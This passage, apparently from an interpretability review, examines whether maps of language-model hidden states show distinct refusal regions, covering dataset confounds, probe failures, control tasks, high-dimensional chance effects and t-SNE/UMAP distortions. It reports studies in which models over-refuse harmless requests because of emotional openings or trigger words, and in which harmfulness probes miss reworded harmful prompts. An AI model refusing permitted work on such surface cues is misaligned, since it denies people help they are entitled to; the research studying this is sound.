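*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared requests with and without an emotional opening sentence, leaving the task unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the emotional opening shifted the hidden states of harmless requests towards refusal, but had no consistent effect on those of harmful requests. Some features of a prompt can therefore cause over-refusal without affecting refusals of harmful requests. But Miao and colleagues measured the shift along a single refusal direction, so their result doesn't require a separate region for over-refusals.

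The number of directions may also depend on the model's training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that when all refusals in the training data begin with the same token, training pushes the hidden states in much the same direction, and that more varied openings can spread the changes over more dimensions. If so, each view could be right about some models, and the extra dimensions might reflect how a model learned to word its refusals more than what it refuses.

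## The view that the map shows the prompts rather than the model

According to the prompt-property view, refused prompts stand apart on a map mainly because their text differs from that of other prompts. The single-direction and several-regions views both assume that they stand apart because of how the model treats them. But if every harmful prompt in a study were a command and every harmless one a question, almost any embedding would separate the two groups, even if this difference had no effect on whether the model refused.

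Many studies leave room for this explanation because they take their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists two popular collections, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), as entirely malicious, and warns that such datasets "enable trivial shortcut learning". A classifier can score well on them by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Researchers still combine collections in this way. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction from 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca instructions.

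When a direction is computed as the difference between the centroids of harmful and harmless prompts, phrasing can outweigh harmfulness. Suppose the first number in a hidden state measures harmfulness and the second measures how much the phrasing resembles AdvBench's. The harmful training prompts lie at (1, 3) and the harmless ones at (0, 0). The direction is then (1, 3), so a prompt at (x, y) scores x + 3y. A boundary at the midpoint score of 5 separates the training prompts perfectly. But a harmful prompt in everyday phrasing, at (1, 0), scores 1 and is classified as harmless, while a harmless prompt in AdvBench's phrasing, at (0, 3), scores 9 and is classified as harmful. Using only the first number would have classified all of these prompts correctly.

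### Near-perfect probes that fail on new prompts

*False Sense of Security* found both kinds of error in real models. The researchers tested seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest margin, on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The prompts came from seven harmful collections and four harmless ones, with at most 500 from each.

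Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the collections used in training. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, and tested them on collections left out of training. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful prompts in training | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
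| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so an accuracy near zero means the probe classified almost all of them as harmless. The threshold may partly explain this. A probe can rank most harmful prompts above most harmless ones and still leave both groups on the harmless side of its boundary, and accuracy on one group at a time can't reveal this. Tsatsos (2026) observed this kind of shift in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, but the same probes ranked a toxic OR-Bench prompt above a harmless one 67 to 84% of the time.

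*False Sense of Security* also tests a naive Bayes classifier, which never sees a hidden state. It counts how often words and short phrases occur in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then picks the group in which a new prompt's words are more probable. On prompts from the training collections it was 84 to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. These collections are therefore too easy to show whether a probe detects anything beyond word choice, though the result doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

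In a harder test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned the form of the instructions. They identified trigger words as the other cue. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words in harmless ways.

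The cleaning was imperfect. GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding substitutes, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some cleaned prompts may have confused a probe simply because they were odd. The rephrasing could also have made the prompts' style closer to that of the harmless training set. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same style would test this, because a probe that depends on style should then classify them as harmless too.

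Still, the failures were consistent. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better on the cleaned prompts, and the choice of layer made little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the first layer was 97.9% accurate on familiar collections and 23.3% accurate on AdvBench. A probe on the last layer was 99.5% and 41.7% accurate. Like Maskey and colleagues' probe for types of refusal, the first-layer probe seemed to succeed on familiar collections before the model had done most of its computation.

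A probe can fail even when the model has the information. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, the models were right 96.5 to 100% of the time. Nobody had trained them to tell these collections apart, but they could still have relied on alarming words, so their answers on the cleaned prompts would be more informative. The study is strong evidence against using a map of mismatched prompts to infer harmfulness. It is weaker evidence about what makes a model refuse, because it takes its labels from the datasets and doesn't record refusals.

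### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, using probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they picked a random label for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to that word wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always be an adverb. No grammatical knowledge helps with these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The probe's selectivity is then

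selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network may have learned grammar too, but its accuracy is poor evidence of that because it could have scored nearly as high by memorising. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

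Whole prompts rarely repeat, so a control task for a refusal map has to assign random labels to something that recurs, such as a topic or a source. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method in this way for hidden states from different positions in a model's reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves any differences between positions but breaks the link between individual states and their labels. The probes beat this second control by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A refusal map could use the same two controls with topics in place of positions.

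Critics have objected to the randomness of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any natural language task.

Selectivity doesn't detect dataset confounds, which is a more serious problem for refusal maps. A probe that separates AdvBench from Alpaca by phrasing alone could score 99% on the real labels and do badly on random ones, which would make it highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that the hidden states encode the target property. That claim is too strong when another property, such as phrasing, correlates with the labels. Control tasks test whether the probe could have memorised its labels, and researchers need other checks to find out what it detected.

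### Baselines from text and from other networks

The easiest of these checks to run is a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs. The researcher trains it on the same prompts as the probe and tests both on prompts where the obvious words are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that identify which capabilities a query requires. On the main test, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate and the text-based classifiers were 83 to 86% accurate. On queries with deliberately deceptive wording, accuracy fell to 60% for the probe and to 36 to 39% for the text-based classifiers, including one that used text-encoder embeddings. The probe had picked up something those classifiers missed. The study isn't about refusal, but it shows that hidden-state probes can pass this check.

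An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights is another useful baseline. It has learned nothing, but it still gives each token its own random vector, so texts that share words have similar average vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT, and a simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. If a probe separates refused from answered prompts as well in the random network as in the trained one, the map is not evidence of anything the model learned.

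*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examines prompts written in various encodings. A permutation test, which compares a score with scores from shuffled labels, would have supported claims about the probe for fourteen encodings. The paper makes such claims for only two, after comparison with a stricter baseline in which decoding was impossible.

Running the prompts through a base model tests whether a pattern comes from chat training. In *False Sense of Security*, base models gave almost the same results as chat models, with 99.2 to 99.6% accuracy on familiar collections and 33 to 47% on AdvBench. The paper reports that chat models did slightly better on new data, but its figures show this only for Gemma. The Llama and Qwen base models did better than their chat versions.

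Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, then applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The share of safe–unsafe pairs that the probes ranked correctly changed by −0.6 to +2.7 percentage points. Much of the separation therefore doesn't depend on chat training, and a map that looks the same before and after that training mostly shows how the pretrained model represents the prompts. Base models also refuse some requests, so this comparison can't entirely rule out that the map reflects refusal.

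The refusal direction may change much more. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the directions in the base and chat versions of OLMo-3-7B, using the same contrasting prompts for both. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Each was almost identical when computed from different halves of the prompts, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. Since the prompts didn't change, most of the chat model's direction must come from its later training. Tsatsos found that chat training turned the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by only 17 to 34 degrees. Both results can be right because Tsatsos averaged hidden states over the end of the prompt's text, while Reblitz-Richardson studied the template token just before the chat model's reply. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that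 harmfulness shows up at the end of the user's text and refusal at the end of the template. But the studies also used different models, and a base model hasn't learned what a chat template means.

### What survives when the wording matches

The best check is to match the safe and unsafe prompts, as XSTest does by using the same alarming words in both. Tsatsos divided the test set into eight groups of related prompts and always tested a probe on a group left out of its training. The probes ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one 88 to 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the best text-only classifier and 51% for prompt length. On these prompts, then, the probes still separate safe from unsafe when the obvious cues are removed.

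On OR-Bench, the probes' scores fell to between 67 and 84%, while the text-only classifier scored 64%. The Llama model's probe beat the classifier by only 3 points, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, compared with at most 3% of everyday Alpaca instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may come from faulty labels. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

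A harmful and a harmless prompt must differ in some words, so no pair can match completely. A hidden state before the reply depends only on the prompt and the model, so anything it predicts is in some sense a property of the prompt, and a sufficiently powerful text classifier could learn to predict it too. If the hidden state predicts better than word counts do, that shows the model has combined the words into something less superficial, which could be harmfulness, topic or refusal.

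A researcher can separate refusal from topic by comparing refused and answered prompts on the same topic. Suppose a study has equal numbers of prompts about weapons and cooking, and the model refuses 80% of the weapons prompts and 10% of the cooking prompts. A classifier that recognises only the topic could predict refusal for every weapons prompt and an answer for every cooking prompt, and it would be right 85% of the time. Within the weapons prompts, it could not tell refused prompts from answered ones, because it would make the same prediction for all of them. Maskey and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found low silhouette scores within tasks.

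### When the wording causes the refusal

Defenders of refusal maps can reply that the model may respond to surface cues. If a word makes the model refuse, a map that separates prompts by that word shows something about the model as well as the prompts.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found this effect in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they added an irrelevant harm-related word to the end of 130 prompts that all eight models had answered, refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

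To see how single words have this effect, Zhang and colleagues added 24 harm-related words and 24 neutral words of matching length to 96 prompts and compared the hidden states. In Qwen3.5-4B, at the position of the added word, 70 to 88% of the difference was specific to that word, and this part barely predicted refusal. At the last tokens before the reply, the part shared by all the harm-related words was twice as large as the part specific to each word. The size of the shared part predicted changes in refusal even for prompts and words that the researchers hadn't used to find it. A map of the hidden states at these last tokens would therefore show something tied to the model's response, rather than the mostly vocabulary differences found at the added word.

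Adding the shared direction to the hidden states, without changing the text, raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, compared with at most 2 for random directions of the same size. This is direct evidence that the models turn a surface cue into a signal to refuse. The token embeddings already contain much of the information needed to predict that signal. Across 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B, a predictor fitted to the embeddings correlated at 0.78 with how far each word pushed the model towards refusal. But the embeddings themselves did not point along the refusal-related direction, so the model must compute the push in its layers. A simple map of wording can therefore predict some refusals without showing how they happen.

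The form of a sentence can matter too. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the model refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements. It also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms, at 25% and 30%. But interfering with the model's response to sentence form led to harmful compliance in only 8% of cases. *Mood Matters* concludes that a separate signal for harmful meaning can sustain the refusal. The two cues that misled the probes in *False Sense of Security* therefore also seem to affect refusals, but don't fully explain them.

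Defenders can also point to interventions, which leave the prompt unchanged. If adding a direction makes a model refuse, the direction must contain something the model uses, even if the prompts used to find it were badly matched. It may also contain much that the model ignores. In the earlier example, the direction was (1, 3), with 1 for harmfulness and 3 for phrasing. Suppose the model refuses whenever harmfulness is above 0.5 and ignores phrasing. Adding (1, 3) to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) would make the model refuse, even though phrasing accounts for nine tenths of the squared distance between the two groups on the map.

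Researchers have to test the parts separately to find out which one matters. Reblitz-Richardson tried this in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of matched requests, copying parts of the model's internal state from one request in a pair to the other. Copying only the part along a single harmfulness direction produced about a third of the shift towards or away from refusal that copying everything did. The test measured projections on the refusal direction instead of replies, partly because this model rarely refuses. The other two-thirds could reflect further aspects of harm, or wording differences that the matching failed to remove.

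## How much structure arises by chance or from the plotting method

Even after matching removes differences in wording, refused and answered prompts may still look separate by chance or because of the plotting method. Hidden states have so many dimensions that even randomly labeled prompts can seem to form groups. Projecting hidden states onto a two-dimensional map can also make weak clusters look strong.

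### Separating random labels

A flat boundary has one weight for each of the *d* dimensions, plus a constant. Give every refused prompt the target +1 and every answered prompt the target −1, and look for weights w and a constant b such that

w·h + b = target

for every prompt's hidden state h. This gives one equation per prompt, with *d* + 1 unknowns. If there are no more prompts than unknowns, and the points are in general position, the equations have a solution whatever the targets are. (General position means that the points have no special alignment. On a flat page, for example, no three of them lie on one line.) A flat boundary can therefore separate 400 such prompts in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling.

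Cover's theorem, from 1965, also covers larger sets. For N points in general position, a flat boundary can separate

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + ... + C(N−1, *d*)]

of the 2^N possible labellings, where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. With four points on a page this gives 14 of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that pair opposite corners. For 400 points, the formula gives exactly half of all labellings in 199 dimensions and practically none in 100.

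### How far apart noise can look

The centroid difference has a similar problem. Suppose 32 prompts labelled refused and 32 labelled answered have hidden states made of pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1. Each coordinate of a centroid averages 32 numbers, so its variance is 1/32, and the difference between two centroids has a variance of 2/32 per coordinate. Over all 4,096 coordinates, the squared length of the difference is about 256, so its length is about 16. With *n* prompts per group, the general formula is

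length ≈ √(2*d*/*n*).

Along this direction each group has a standard deviation of about 1, so the two groups look 16 standard deviations apart. The gap appears because every prompt is included in its own group's centroid, which tilts the direction slightly towards that prompt. New prompts did not influence the direction, so their average projection is the same in both groups, and the midpoint boundary classifies half of them correctly.

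Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the illusion weaker. If the variances along the principal components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the squared length of the noise difference is about 2Σλ/*n*, and the variance of the prompts along it is about Σλ²/Σλ. Dividing the first by the second and taking the square root gives a gap of

√(2D/*n*) standard deviations, where D = (Σλ)²/Σλ².

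D is the participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimension. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one line and *d* when the variation is equal in every direction (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). If one of ten directions has a variance of 9 and the others have 1, D is 3.6. With D = 100 and 32 prompts per group, noise produces a gap of 2.5 standard deviations instead of 16, and the midpoint boundary still labels about 89% of the original prompts correctly.

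### How many dimensions hidden states use

Several measurements put real hidden states much closer to 100 dimensions than to 4,096. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) collected hidden states for 200 prompts from a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and a Qwen model with 2,048. Almost all the variation lay in the first 50 to 140 components. D can't exceed the number of components that account for this variation. With 32 prompts per group, 140 components would allow a chance gap of at most about 3 standard deviations.

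The number of prompts also limits such counts, as *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) notes for D. With 200 prompts, pure noise in 4,096 dimensions would give a measured D of only about 190. We can therefore learn little from a value near the number of prompts, though a drop at 50 to 140 components is harder to attribute to the sample size of 200.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are lower still. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the surface the data lie on. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, whose widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values of 5 to 38 for widths up to 4,096. These figures can't simply replace D in the formula, because a curved surface can spread over more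 dimensions than its intrinsic dimension. For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but points spread evenly around it have a D of 2.

The chance gap may also vary with depth. Kim scanned 58 open models and found that middle layers usually needed more principal components than layers near either end (*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, 2026). Kim measured activity inside each layer's feed-forward network instead of hidden states. If hidden states follow the same pattern, chance alone would make groups look further apart in the middle layers, where some studies find refused and answered prompts most clearly separated.

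The result about random labels still holds when the effective dimension is low, because directions with almost no variation count towards the dimension in Cover's theorem. A probe can use these directions by giving them very large weights. This is another reason to penalise large weights and test on held-out prompts.

Some published separations are far too large to be noise. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the centroids of Varshney's harmful and harmless prompts were 33 to 61 times the typical spread along one dimension apart. With 256 prompts per group and 1,536 dimensions, noise alone would put them about 3.5 times that spread apart. Smaller separations deserve more suspicion. In 100 dimensions, a direction estimated from 20 over-refusals and 20 answered prompts would show a gap of about 3.2 standard deviations between them even if both groups came from the same distribution.

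### Nearly equal distances

High dimensions also make the distances that clustering methods use more nearly equal. If each coordinate is independent noise with standard deviation 1, two random prompts in *d* dimensions are about √(2*d*) apart, with a standard deviation of about 1 whatever *d* is. In 4,096 dimensions the typical distance is 90.5, so most pairs are within about 1% of it. In 100 dimensions the typical distance is 14.1, and the standard deviation is about 7% of it.

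In high dimensions, silhouette scores can be low even when groups are well separated. Suppose two groups in 100 dimensions have centroids 5 standard deviations apart. The midpoint boundary would classify 99.4% of prompts correctly. But prompts are typically 14.1 standard deviations apart within a group and √(200 + 25) = 15 apart between groups, so the silhouette score is only about 0.06. In 4,096 dimensions, the same gap would give a score below 0.002. Maskey and colleagues' low scores for refusal within tasks therefore don't show that refused and answered prompts overlap. Comparing those scores with the higher ones for tasks is safer, because both come from the same space.

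A prompt near the average of all the others can become a hub, meaning the nearest neighbour of a large share of the set. In noise, the centre is about √*d* from every prompt, while the prompts are about √(2*d*) from one another, so a prompt at the centre is about 30% closer to the others than they are to one another. Under the nearest-neighbour rule with *k* = 1, that prompt's label would determine nearly every prediction.

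A few dominant dimensions cause a different distortion. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, that coordinate accounts for 71% of the average squared distance, and D falls to about 2. If it followed prompt length, the map would mostly show prompt length. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread would fix this but would also enlarge coordinates that contain only noise.

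When embeddings share a large average vector, even unrelated prompts have high cosine similarity. If the shared part of each vector is three times as long as the individual part, two unrelated prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* subtracts the average from its embeddings before measuring their dimension, because otherwise the average direction dominates the result.

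### What t-SNE and UMAP do to clusters

t-SNE and UMAP both adjust to the local density around each point, which removes most information about a cluster's real size. If one cluster of refusals is ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE uses a σ ten times as large for its points. The ratio of distance to σ stays the same, so the probabilities within the cluster do too, and the two clusters appear at similar sizes. UMAP's σ adjusts in the same way. A tight cluster on either map may therefore contain prompts that are far apart in the model.

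t-SNE also ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. Adding C to every squared distance multiplies every neighbour's weight by exp(−C/2σ²), and that factor cancels when the program makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 4 between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. After adding 100 to each, they are 101 and 104, and the score is 0.015. t-SNE would draw exactly the same map for both.

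Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that a perfectly clustered t-SNE map can come from data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. To demonstrate this, they took measurements of 2,638 cells and made the distances between cells nearly equal while keeping each cell's neighbours in the same order. The resulting t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both versions, but in different places.

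They also started with 200 equidistant points, which have no clusters, and changed the distances by at most about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew very different maps, and UMAP was also very unstable. The researchers chose these changes deliberately, so ordinary data are unlikely to produce a particular misleading picture. But noise in 4,096 dimensions also produces distances that vary by only 1%.

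Ignoring a constant also helps t-SNE show clusters that noise would otherwise hide, because dimensions of pure noise add roughly the same amount to every squared distance. In one test, Bergam and colleagues drew points from two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as dimensions were added, but the two groups remained clear on the map. Linderman and Steinerberger had already proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. Clear clusters on the map may therefore be real, but how clear they look is a poor guide to how strong they are.

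A single point can also make a map misleading. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the centre. The added point became a hub, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, though the PCA map hardly changed. One such point affected the UMAP map less, but adding several could still change it considerably.

t-SNE can also hide outliers, because it gives even the most isolated point some neighbours and draws it near them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds separate from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in. On a refusal map, t-SNE could likewise hide a rare kind of refusal among ordinary ones.

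### A case for nonlinear refusal

These distortions matter for a study that disputes the single-direction view, *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025). Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues gave six chat models, each with at most 3.2 billion parameters, equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions from two existing collections. They recorded the hidden state at the last token after the attention step and after the feed-forward network in each layer. They then reduced the states with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP and measured how well the two groups separated on each map.

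Their measure was the generalised discrimination value (GDV). It rescales each coordinate to a standard deviation of one half, subtracts the average distance between groups from the average distance within them, and divides by the square root of the number of dimensions. Zero means no separation, and −1 means very strong separation. The table gives each method's best score and the layer that produced it.

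| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.45 (layer 12 of 16) | −0.62 (9) | −0.69 (16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 (layer 24 of 28) | −0.60 (11) | −0.80 (15) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.46 (layer 1 of 24) | −0.73 (5) | −0.87 (5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −0.44 (layer 4 of 28) | −0.71 (2) | −0.89 (18) |
| Bloom-560M | −0.41 (layer 5 of 24) | −0.60 (23) | −0.65 (22) |
| Bloom-3B | −0.40 (layer 6 of 30) | −0.63 (28) | −0.66 (25) |

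Hildebrandt and colleagues reason that PCA can show only linear structure, while t-SNE and UMAP can also show curved structure. If refusal lay along a single straight direction, PCA should capture it, and the other two methods should add little. But both scored better than PCA in all six models. UMAP also split the harmful prompts in Qwen2-1.5B into smaller clusters, which might correspond to different kinds of harm. They conclude that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional.

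The scores do show that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in these models' hidden states. None of the three methods uses the labels, so the separation can't come from fitting a boundary or a centroid difference to random labels. But the labels come from the collections, so the difference could lie in wording or source. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not classify prompts by whether the models refused them.

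The comparison between methods is much weaker evidence, because t-SNE and UMAP pack neighbours together. They can therefore score better than PCA even when a flat boundary perfectly separates the original groups.

The GDV also puts PCA at a disadvantage. *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the score as a way to measure separation "without projecting the data". In one of its examples, two round clusters centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), about seven standard deviations apart, score −0.72. PCA would rotate these points so that the gap runs along the first axis and the second contains only the scatter within the clusters. The GDV then stretches the second axis to the same width as the first, and the score weakens to about −0.40, although the rotation hasn't changed the distances between the points.

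On a PCA map with two components, two equally large groups with the same bell-shaped scatter can't score much below −0.45, however far apart they are. The limit is somewhat lower if one group is more compact, as Hildebrandt and colleagues describe for the harmful prompts in Llama-3.2-3B. Unlike PCA axes, t-SNE and UMAP axes can be correlated, so scores on those maps can get close to −1. The study doesn't give the number of components, but if it used two, its PCA scores of −0.40 to −0.51 are about what perfect linear separation would produce.

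The methods' best scores also come from different layers. For Llama-3.2-3B, the table compares PCA at layer 24 with t-SNE at layer 11 and UMAP at layer 15. Each is the best of 56 candidates, two hidden states from each of the model's 28 layers. The study reports no scores from the original space and no results from shuffled labels, held-out prompts or repeated runs with different random starts.

Refusal could still be nonlinear, as Winninger's results suggest. A researcher could test this by fitting a flat boundary and a flexible one to the same hidden states and comparing their accuracy on held-out prompts. If the flat boundary already classifies almost all the prompts correctly, a curved one can improve on it only slightly.

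### Testing separation against shuffled labels

Computing the separation in the original space avoids the distortions of a flat map. But silhouette scores tend to be low there, so the researcher needs to know what score to expect by chance. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the labels among the prompts many times and recomputing the score after each shuffle. In the earlier example of eight prompts, there are 70 ways to choose which four to label as refused. Only the real labelling and its reverse put the centroids this far apart, so shuffled labels would produce a gap this large 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time.

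Larger sets have too many labellings to try them all, so researchers try a random sample of shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the *p*-value is one plus the number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels, all divided by 1,000. Researchers have to repeat the whole procedure for each shuffle. If they chose the best of 56 layers and positions for the real labels, they should choose the best of the 56 again for every shuffle.

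Vera used shuffled labels to check probes that predict, from a model's hidden state, whether it will answer a question correctly. Each setting had only 200 questions, with tens of thousands of numbers per question, so the probes could easily overfit. With shuffled labels, they performed about as well as guessing on test questions, as they should. Several probes with real labels did much better on training questions than on test questions, and Vera advises caution in interpreting them.

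Like a control task, a permutation test can't separate refusal from other properties that correlate with the labels. Shuffling labels only within each topic rules out topic as the explanation. Paraphrases of one prompt should share a label in every shuffle, because they aren't independent evidence.

For t-SNE and UMAP maps, the researcher should also repeat the plot with several random starts and settings, and distrust clusters that appear in only some of the plots. Clusters that persist can still look much stronger than they are, because t-SNE would plot Bergam and colleagues' altered data as consistently as the original.

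### Clusters chosen from the same data

Clusters found by k-means or HDBSCAN need a different test, because the algorithm has already searched for groups that are far apart. Suppose prompts form a single bell curve along one dimension, with no clusters, and k-means cuts it in the middle. The averages of the two halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. With 100 prompts, an ordinary *t*-test would give a statistic of about 13, where 2 is usually enough to claim a difference. The average silhouette score is about 0.56, which is reasonable clustering by the usual rule of thumb.

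Held-out prompts don't solve this if the researcher assigns each one to the nearest cluster. The same cut would divide them, so the new groups would be just as far apart. A better test is to compare the clusters on something that wasn't used to form them, such as how often the model refuses the held-out prompts in each. Even then, a difference in refusal rates shows only that refusal varies across the space, possibly gradually.

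To test whether the hidden states form separate clusters at all, a researcher can simulate datasets from a single Gaussian with the same covariance, cluster each one, and count how often the result scores as well as the real one. If few do, that rules out a single Gaussian, but not a continuous cloud with a more complicated shape. Selective tests instead compare the gap between the clusters with the gap expected by chance among datasets that would have led the algorithm to choose the same clusters.

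Maskey and colleagues set their tasks before they looked at any hidden states, so their task clusters don't have this problem. Hildebrandt and colleagues noticed their smaller clusters of harmful prompts on the UMAP map, so those clusters need such a test.

### Random vectors as a control

Random data can produce striking geometric patterns. Park and colleagues reported that in the language model Gemma-2B, the vector for a general concept such as "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". They also found that the vectors for related categories form the corners of regular shapes. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with the same code on categories of unrelated objects and found the same right angles and shapes. Both patterns also appeared when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors, which correspond to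 the words it can produce. The vectors for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

This is partly because Park and colleagues first apply a transformation called whitening, which makes the word vectors as close to perpendicular as possible. The number of dimensions explains the rest. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. The corners are also unsurprising, because a random point in so many dimensions almost never lies inside the shape formed by a modest number of others.

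The same calculation applies to refusal directions. If all 4,096 dimensions count equally, a cosine similarity of 0.1, like the one Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal, is more than six standard deviations above chance. If the variation is uneven, the participation ratio *D* replaces *d*, and with *D* = 100 the same similarity is only one standard deviation above chance. Two directions with a similarity near zero may therefore represent separate properties, or one may be mostly noise. A split-half check would help distinguish these cases.

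Some of the concept geometry passes a stricter control. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) estimated each concept's direction from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The held-out words projected further along the direction than random words did, so the directions contain information about the concepts, and chance alone doesn't explain the pattern. But embeddings built only from how often words occur together gave similar results, with more variation, so the pattern isn't evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

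## Whether separate regions mean separate mechanisms

Even if refusals fall into separate regions, and neither chance nor the plotting method explains the separation, prompts from all the regions could still trigger the same refusal mechanism later in the model. A map shows where prompts lie but not what the model does next. One tight cluster might also contain prompts that the model refuses for unrelated reasons.

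Two hypothetical models have hidden states that contain two numbers. The first measures how harmful a request is, and the second measures how much of what the model needs to answer is missing. One model refuses if the sum of the numbers is above 10, and the other refuses if either number alone is above 10. Both refuse a harmful request at (12, 0) and an unanswerable one at (0, 12), so these two requests look the same on both models' maps.

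Two kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms if disabling either one leaves the other working. The answer can depend on which step the researcher disables. Erasing the harm number leaves both models refusing the unanswerable request, so both models detect the two problems separately. But in the model that adds the numbers, both kinds of refusal depend on that later addition, so disabling it would stop both.

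| Test | Model that adds the numbers | Model that checks each number |
|---|---|---|
| Add 12 to either number of a prompt at (1, 1) | refuses | refuses |
| Erase the harm number of the request at (0, 12) | refuses | refuses |
| Remove the average of the two directions from (12, 0) or (0, 12) | answers | answers |
| Try a prompt at (6, 6) | refuses | answers |

Only the last test tells the models apart. Most published experiments resemble the first three.

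### Eleven kinds of refusal

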